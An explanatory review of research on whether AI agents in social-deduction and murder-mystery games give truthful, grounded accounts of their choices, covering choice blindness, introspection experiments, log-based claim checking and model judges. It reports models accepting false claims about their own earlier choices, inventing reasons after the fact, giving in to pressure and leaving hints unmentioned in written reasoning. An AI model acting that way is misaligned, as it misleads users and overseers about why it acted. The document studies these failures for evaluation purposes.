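In a study separate from the Jubensha study by Wu and colleagues, Wu tested choice blindness in people and models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

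The participants reported only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate" information. Other justifications for unreported swaps still referred to the response the person had originally picked, so someone who doesn't object may still retain some trace of their real choice.

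In the version for models, 15 models compared 200 pairs of responses and gave reasons for their choices. Each model then received a message calmly stating that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asking what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a choice it had not made. It first preferred response B because B tried to move the discussion towards practical steps, and it criticised A as repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for answering the question directly and criticised B for going off on a tangent.

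The models had an advantage over the people, since their original choice and reasoning were still in the transcript. Wu therefore reran the test with only "A" or "B" as the model's first answer. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models. It rose most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and the abstract's statement that blindness surged to over 50 percent comes from this result. Six models almost always caught the false claim in both versions, and one did better without its earlier reasoning.

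Wu concludes that successful models detect the false claim by checking text, not by monitoring themselves. Checking text would be enough for many purposes in a game, because an agent can look up its vote to correct a player who misremembers it. But when DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim, the letter that contradicted it was still in the prompt. The model failed to retrieve its own choice and invented a reason for the opposite one.

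Open pressure made models give in much more often than a calm false statement did. Wu correctly reminded the models of their choice, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate at which the 13 models gave in was 91.4 percent. Most of these models were from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

A label can also affect how firmly a model keeps to an answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it was displayed as the model's own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, displaying it made no significant difference, with the model changing its mind in 33.2 percent of cases when it saw the answer and 31.3 percent when it didn't.

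The informed-accuracy test in the ThinkThrice quiz uses the same kind of label, which may make an agent more willing to defend the answer it is given.

### Learning a preference without being able to report it

A model's account of its choices can also be accurate. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make decisions for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine or Prometheus choosing a hotel. Each character had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. The weights were random, so common sense could not reveal them. A character's score for an option x is

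U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight for attribute i, and the fraction rescales the attribute to run from 0 to 1.

In a made-up example with two attributes, Prometheus gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 40. A small, quiet hotel with a rescaled noise level of 0.2 and size of 0.3 scores −20 + 12 = −8. A large, loud one with a noise level of 0.7 and size of 0.9 scores −70 + 36 = −34, so Prometheus picks the quiet one. The model was trained only on which option was right, not on the weights.

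The researchers then used the model's choices to infer the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it to report those weights as numbers. They call the correlation between the inferred and reported weights "faithfulness". The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed sharply during training.

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the character's weights | Faithfulness of the self-report |
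|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model usually chose as Prometheus would, but its reports of how it chose were poor. The reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose equally well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

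An accurate report could still be a coincidence, or come from a part of the model that played no role in the decision. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also require the report to depend causally on the process it describes. They call this "grounding", a different sense of the word from a claim being grounded in a script.

Researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character and chose well, but only one reported its preferences faithfully. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns using a similarity measure that is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

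The location of the components supports the same conclusion. These models process text through a stack of 64 layers. Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both the faithful and the unfaithful models. It also contributed most to choosing in the faithful models, but in the unfaithful models layer 49 did. Reproducing the same share of the trained behaviour on one task, using the components that mattered for the other, also took 8 to 12 times fewer components in the faithful models than in the unfaithful ones.

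The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity could be a "correct confabulator", one that gives an accurate account without drawing on the process behind its choices.

This experiment is the closest to an agent explaining its character's decisions, but the decisions are far simpler than a vote in a murder mystery. The model reports a settled preference expressed as five numbers, whereas Wang's agent would have to report which parts of a conversation thousands of words long led to one vote.

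### The evidence for introspection

Researchers disagree about whether models can observe anything about their own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the concept. He then added this vector to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

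Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time at the best setting. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

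Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intentional and made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect.

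The model therefore seems to have used an earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own. Its explanation was still false, because the experimenter had inserted the word "bread". Lindsey similarly warns that although the injected-thought experiments confirm that the model detected and named a concept, its descriptions of what the thought felt like may be embellishment.

### The objection and the replies

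*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal information that the input alone doesn't provide, and the model must represent its own state as a state of itself. Lindsey's injections meet the first condition because the input text stays the same. To illustrate the second, Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. Its reports would often be correct without any self-monitoring.

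They also tested whether models were detecting injections specifically or anything odd. In some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the choice was between "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on Lindsey's original test but often labelled these prompt-only trials as injections. When the choices also included manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen strongly favoured "nothing".

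The test doesn't show that the models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice a tune in their head without remembering hearing it. They also had no access to the Claude models' activations. Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what a model can do, says the mechanism may be shallow, and does not directly demonstrate that the model represents its own states. Much of the disagreement is therefore over what "introspection" should imply.

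*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, reports that some internal features in Gemma3-27B respond to many kinds of injection and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Two opposite vectors sometimes both triggered detection, which a single direction meaning "yes" couldn't explain. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want, though it predates their objection and doesn't include their obsessed prompts.

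Other results favour a modest interpretation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, reports that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying it, and that they often guess common words. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also describes detection as far more reliable than identification. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models an injection makes "yes" more likely regardless of the question, a problem that did not affect the large Claude models.

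Researchers can avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking the model which of several sentences they altered. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using nine sentences and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
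|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even with random, untrained weights, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time. The injection leaves an easily read trace, so the finished model could succeed without a broad ability to inspect its own processing. Rubin and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out introspection, because they didn't establish whether the model uses the same trace as the classifier.

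Even the narrower interpretation justifies caution in a game. The injection experiments test whether a model notices an artificial disturbance, which is much easier than identifying which clue decided a vote. A game agent also speaks as a character. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B made no false reports of injections when it answered as an ordinary assistant, but it confabulated when the researchers rewrote the exchange as a dialogue between named characters or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state.

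### What a stated reason is worth in a game

When Wang's agent explains its vote by saying that Dr. Ling changed her story, the evaluator can check whether she did and whether the agent recorded that reason before voting. If the reason appears in an earlier note, the agent didn't make it up after the vote.

An agent's written reasoning may still leave out the cause of its move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one, every worked example listed the correct answer first, and the models came to favour the first option, much as the people in the stocking experiment favoured the right-hand pair. In another, researchers put hints in the prompt, and the models used them but said so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

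A plausible explanation for a vote is not evidence of its cause, because a good player could explain a vote for anybody on the ship just as plausibly. To test a supposed cause, the evaluator has to change it and see whether the vote changes. In the example below, which uses made-up figures, the evaluator copies the game just before the vote and runs each version of the prompt 100 times.

| Version of the prompt | Votes for Dr. Ling |
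|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Ling's story stays the same throughout | 68 |
| Ling's name moves from first to last on the ballot | 25 |

Changing her story had almost no effect on the votes, but the order of the names had a large one. The agent's explanation was grounded and sensible, but it did not describe what caused the votes. If the second version had reduced the votes to 25, her story would have been a real cause. Even then, the agent might have reached the right explanation by rereading the conversation and guessing, as an onlooker would.

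## How do evaluators check whether an agent's claims are grounded?

If a game keeps records, an evaluator can check them once to see whether an agent was really in the storage room, whereas finding out what caused a single vote can take hundreds of repeated runs. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game that records everything its agents do, then checked what the agents said against the records.

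The game resembles *Among Us*, a video game in which a ship's crew looks for the killer on board. Five of the six agents are Geese, the crew, and one is a Duck, the impostor. They move between ten rooms in time steps called ticks. The Geese carry out tasks in particular rooms, while the Duck pretends to work and can kill a Goose in the same room. Each agent sees only nearby players, through a picture and a short text. When someone reports a body or rings the emergency bell, the survivors take turns speaking, then vote on whom to eject.

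### From speech to verdict

The check has four steps:

1. Software reads the game log and rebuilds each agent's path tick by tick, including rooms the agent only passed through.
2. GPT-5.5 splits each statement from a meeting into claims of five types: location (including routes), sighting, activity, accusation and defence of another player.
3. Software turns each claim's time reference, such as "when I found the body", into a range of ticks.
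4. Ordinary code compares the claim with the log and gives a verdict of true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable.

A "wrong room" claim gives the right activity but the wrong place. A near miss is a claim such as "I was there the whole time" from an agent that was there only briefly. For accusations, the code checks separately whether the target was the Duck and what evidence the accuser had.

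In a constructed example, Alice, a Goose, starts in the cafeteria, walks to medbay and works on a task there until tick 10. At tick 9, Bob, the Duck, is in security, where he has just killed Frank. Another player calls a meeting. Alice has not seen Bob, and nobody has mentioned him when she speaks: "I went from the cafeteria to medbay and did my task there. I saw Bob in security at tick 9. I think he killed Frank to keep him quiet."

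| Part of the statement | Claim type | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice went from the cafeteria to medbay | Location (route) | She visited both rooms in that order | True |
| She did her task in medbay | Activity | She worked on it there | True |
| She saw Bob in security at tick 9 | Sighting | Bob was there, but Alice was in medbay | False |
| Bob is the killer | Accusation | Bob is the Duck, but Alice had no evidence against him | Correct but unsupported |
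| Bob wanted to keep Frank quiet | None | Nothing | Not checked |

The sighting is false because the two players could not see each other. If Alice had said only "Bob was in security at tick 9", the statement would have been a location claim, and the code would have marked it true because Bob was there. A lucky guess about another player's position can therefore pass the check.

The second step omits Bob's supposed motive because the accusation format has fields for the accuser, the target and the accuser's confidence, but none for a reason.

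### What the log revealed

Yuan and colleagues first tested how accurately the system checked claims. A person reviewed 200 random claims and found that the system had extracted and judged 199 correctly. The person also listed all 223 claims in 20 statements, and the system had found 220 of them. Extracting the claims took about 12,000 tokens per game, compared with about 297,000 for playing it.

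The agents then played 270 games using three models, all of which now have successors. In some games one model played every role, and in others the Duck was a different model from the Geese. The table gives percentages for each model when it played the Geese.

| Model playing the Geese | Games won | False location and sighting claims | Accusations from direct observation | Accusations from testimony | Unsupported accusations |
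|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4 | 11.5 | 41.8 | 48.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1 | 17.3 | 47.0 | 40.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 16.4 | 45.1 | 42.8 | 12.1 |
| All games | 75.6 | 15.1 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |

About one in seven checkable claims about places and sightings (15.1 percent) was false. That figure is the average for all three models, although the paper's abstract gives it as the rate for the strongest agent. Claude had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.5, which won most often, was above the average. For example, a Goose said it watched Diana leave security at tick 4, when Diana was already dead.

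These percentages depend on how the system divides speech into claims. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the extractor for 30 of the games, the number of claims per game rose from 60.4 to 71.6. The share of false location and sighting claims rose from 12.4 to 21.4 percent, a rise larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table. GPT-5.5 had missed hardly any claims in the human check, so Claude probably divided statements more finely or counted vaguer statements as claims. The shares for accusations changed by less than three points.

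### Right for no reason

A Goose who accuses one of four other living players at random has a 25 percent chance of naming the Duck. Some unsupported accusations will therefore be correct, as Alice's was. A supported accusation can also be wrong, for example if a Goose sees Eve leave the room where the body is but the Duck left a moment earlier.

Win rates don't measure this difference because a correct vote counts the same whatever led to it. Playing against a Claude Duck, Claude Geese won 90.0 percent of their games and GPT-5.5 Geese won 93.3 percent. But the GPT-5.5 Geese had about twice the rate of false location and sighting claims (19.1 percent against 10.2 percent) and of unsupported accusations (16.2 percent against 7.7 percent).

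The evidence categories for accusations are loose. "Direct observation" requires only that the accuser saw the target, was at the scene of the killing or called the meeting, so glimpsing the target in the cafeteria could be enough. "Testimony" requires only that another player named the target earlier in the same meeting. If Alice accuses Bob on a hunch and three players who have never seen Bob then accuse him too, the system counts one unsupported accusation and three based on testimony.

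A reasonable accusation can also be labeled unsupported. In the printed example of an unsupported accusation, a Goose who has seen nobody suspects Bob because of his "route and timing". Comparing players' accounts of their movements can be sound reasoning, and those accounts are testimony, but the accusation counts as unsupported because nobody had previously named Bob as a suspect. The categories record whether the accuser had a possible source of evidence, not whether the evidence justified the conclusion.

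False claims by the Duck need separate treatment because its role permits lying. On average, 22.1 percent of the Duck's checkable claims were false, and Yuan and colleagues count these as deception, though a Duck can also misremember. One Duck said that Eve was alive in security at about tick 12, when she was already dead. This is the same kind of error as the Goose's claim about Diana, and it is labeled differently only because a Duck made it. Almost none of the Ducks' false claims were near misses, which fits either clumsy lying or honest mistakes.

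### Scoring a reason without a log

A game log can show that Bob entered the storage room and had a task there, but not that he went there because of the task. In a murder mystery, the character script is the record of events before the game, and it includes a motive only if a writer added one. To score an agent's claims about motives, evaluators therefore need something else to compare them with.

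Evaluators can compare a model's account of a character's thoughts with the thoughts the author wrote. *Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 405 passages from the *A Song of Ice and Fire* novels that include a character's thoughts. The researchers removed the thoughts and asked models to supply them from a character profile and the preceding text. In one passage, Ned Stark has just confronted Cersei, and the missing thought is his doubt about what he would do if another child threatened his own children. For another 211 scenes, in which the novels don't give the character's thoughts, the researchers built reference answers from analyses by fans and literary experts.

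Human raters gave the best systems 3.2 out of 5 on the author's thoughts and 4.4 on the second set. Xu and colleagues explain that reproducing a particular thought is harder than producing a plausible one. The gap matters when scoring invented motives, because an agent can do well on plausibility without knowing the actual reason.

The marking scale also encourages additions. For the author's thoughts, a 5 requires every element of the reference answer plus "reasonable additional context or elaboration", and a 4 also requires some additional context. Suppose the reference answer for Boatman Wang is that the offer was too tempting. An agent that gave only this reason would not meet the description for either mark, while one that also mentioned his son's debts might get a 5. For the second set, the printed prompt shows the judge only the profile, the scene and the generated thought, not the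 reference answer.

The task also differs from a test of groundedness in a more basic way, because the researchers deliberately removed the thought from the text and the model has to guess it or remember the novel. A good guess earns marks and "I can't tell" does not, but a player questioning Wang would prefer "I can't tell" to a guess. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that expert analyses can be subjective and that even an original monologue may omit part of a character's thinking.

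Multiple-choice tests make scoring easier but, like WellPlay, usually rule out the answer "not stated". The prompt in *MotiveBench* (2025) has six options and an instruction to pick one at random if the question doesn't contain enough information. *MultivationBench* (2026) tests whether models follow characters' motivations through a whole story. The best model got every question in a story right only 0.8 percent of the time, but this measure is strict. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference exactly in about 35 percent of cases, and at that rate it would get five independent questions all right only 0.5 percent of the time. Both tests concern characters in a given text, not a life story an agent has made up during a game.

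### Recording what the evidence suggested

Evaluators can also record which conclusion the evidence favoured just before an agent acted. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, software outside the language model estimates every player's role in nine-player Werewolf. It keeps a separate estimate for each observer, based only on events that observer could see. For each new event, hand-written rules update the probability p that a player has a certain role:

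logit(new p) = logit(old p) + w × d × c

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction the event points, and c is how credible the observer finds the event's source.

In a made-up example, a villager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Raj is a werewolf, and Emma then accuses him. With w = 1.2, d = 1 and c = 0.5, the logit rises by 0.6 and the probability rises to 44 percent. If the villager hardly trusts Emma, so that c is 0.1, the probability rises to only 33 percent. Anyone who reads the record can see which event changed the estimate and by how much.

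Such a record adds a judgement of how strong the evidence was, which the categories in *QUACK* lack. If an agent calls Raj the obvious suspect when the record puts him at 10 percent, an evaluator has a reason to look for an unsupported inference. The standard is rough, though. In the games where only the good side received the estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for a random pick from the other eight players.

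The record also contains the software's estimates rather than the model's. When the researchers showed agents these estimates, the agents' choices matched the top suspect in only about 21 percent of cases. Even so, the good side won 39.0 percent of 200 games with the estimates, compared with 20.5 percent of 200 games with the same random seeds but no estimates.

The good side won 31.3 percent of games when only the werewolves received the estimates and 25.3 percent when only the good side did. These results don't fit the obvious explanation that the estimates helped villagers find werewolves. The researchers leave the cause open and suggest repeating the games with shuffled estimates, which would show whether the content matters or only the presence of an extra section in the prompt. Until someone does this, an evaluator can't assume that an agent acted on an estimate just because it was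 in the prompt.

A mismatch between the record and a vote may be a mistake, a sensible response to something the rules missed, or a trick, as when a werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent. The researchers define these three types but haven't tested whether raters can tell them apart. The method covers only beliefs about other players' roles and the agent's choices during play, so it can't check claims about why Wang joined the drug trade.

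### How far to trust a model judge

Comparing a stated motive with a script requires reading and judgement, so researchers often use another language model to do it. Zhong and colleagues provide the closest test for murder mysteries. On a sample of 100 explanations of the murderer's actions and motives, the average marks of three model judges had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human marks, and about 80 percent of the marks were within three points of the human ones on a 100-point scale. For ratings of role-playing, the correlation was 0.62.

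Their results also show why a test of script facts can't replace a test of motives. GPT-4V, an old model, scored 92.4 out of 100 for understanding long scripts but only 26.4 for explaining the actions and motives of another character, the murderer.

Model judges seem most reliable when the question is narrow. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured agreement between a model judge and one of the paper's authors on several tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.96 for deciding whether a model had refused a request, 0.44 for how well it followed instructions specific to its role, and 0.12 for how well it followed general instructions. The researchers attribute the lowest figure to cases where several responses were equally good.

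Other recent studies of role-play report anything from fair to excellent agreement:

- In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose own scores had a correlation of 0.88.
- In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of three people in 90 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on which quality of the character they were comparing.
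- In *CPO* (2025), the best judge picked the better of two dialogues 73.9 percent of the time when all five human annotators agreed, and less often when they didn't.

Disagreement among human raters doesn't explain every case where a judge fails to match their ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators gave 300 responses nearly identical ratings, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators, so a judge whose ratings differ greatly from theirs is probably wrong.

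The way researchers run the comparison can also make the judge look more reliable than it is. Annotators in *ArcANE* (2026) called 81.9 percent of a judge's verdicts plausible. They then gave their own scores, which had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the judge's, but they had already seen the judge's verdicts. The paper acknowledges that this procedure measures how much people adjust a score, not whether they would have reached it independently.

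Some judges have trouble even identifying who is speaking. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models which of several characters had spoken the second line of a short exchange. The best model was right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for people. The researchers had kept only items that were hard for another model, and the models date from 2025, so current judges may do better. Mixing up speakers would be a serious fault in a judge of murder mysteries, because a motive in Secretary Wen's script does not support a claim by Wang.

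A strong correlation with human scores doesn't show that a judge can detect invented motives. A judge that scores every answer ten points higher than humans do would still correlate perfectly with their scores.

Inventions are also hard to count when they are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are inventions, and that a judge catches 45 of them but also flags 5 percent of the 950 grounded claims. The judge classifies about 95 percent of the claims correctly, yet more than half of the claims it flags are grounded. An evaluator who relied on the flags would report nearly twice as many inventions as there were. Evaluators can correct for this by having people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims, with the script in front of them and the judge's verdict hidden.

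### A record for each claim

An evaluator can combine these methods by keeping a small record for every claim, instead of giving the whole answer one score:

1. **Save the material.** Keep the exact prompt for each turn, any private notes and the complete game log.
2. **Split the answer.** Treat a reason as a claim of its own. "I quarrelled with Yang because he cheated me" contains a quarrel and a motive, and only the quarrel may be in the script.
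3. **Find the source.** Note the line of script, observation or testimony that supports the claim, or write "none". Trace testimony back to the first speaker, in case it was the agent itself. Forking the game before the question can expose a reason that changes, but even a stable reason needs a source.
4. **Check access.** Decide whether the character could have known the source, even if it was in the model's prompt. Where leaks are likely, measure net use with twin scenes.
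5. **Check the inference.** Decide whether the source states the claim, strongly implies it or falls short. A true conclusion is not enough, which is also the principle behind informed accuracy in the ThinkThrice quiz.
6. **Check the role.** Note whether the rules let this player lie, and whether the detail could affect the puzzle.

Suppose Wang's script mentions a quarrel with Boss Yang but gives no reason. Dr. Ling has told Wang, falsely, that his son died owing Yang money, and nobody has told Wang where Secretary Wen was that night. The five claims below are made-up examples of what the agent playing Wang could say. The last column shows how the label would change if Wang were the murderer.

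| Claim | Source | Could Wang know it? | Does the source support it? | Label for a civilian | Label for the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I quarrelled with Yang." | Wang's script | Yes | Yes | Grounded | Grounded |
| "He had cheated me at cards." | None | – | – | Invented motive | Possible strategic lie |
| "My son died owing him money." | Ling's testimony | Yes | Yes | Grounded but false | Grounded but false |
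| "So Yang must have killed him." | Ling's testimony | Yes | No | Unsupported inference | Probably the same |
| "Wen was in the duct at 23:00." | Wen's script | No | Yes | Access violation | Access violation |

A murderer might invent a trivial quarrel over cards to hide a more serious one, so the second claim could be a strategic lie. The fourth would be a strange lie, because it gives the speaker a reason to kill Yang. A list of planned lies or an earlier private note may settle such cases. If neither exists, labeling the claim "unresolved" is better than guessing the agent's purpose.

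Evaluators should report the final count for each label separately, along with the number of claims of each kind. An agent that makes 100 claims about times and two about motives could have an error rate of about 2 percent even if it invented both motives.
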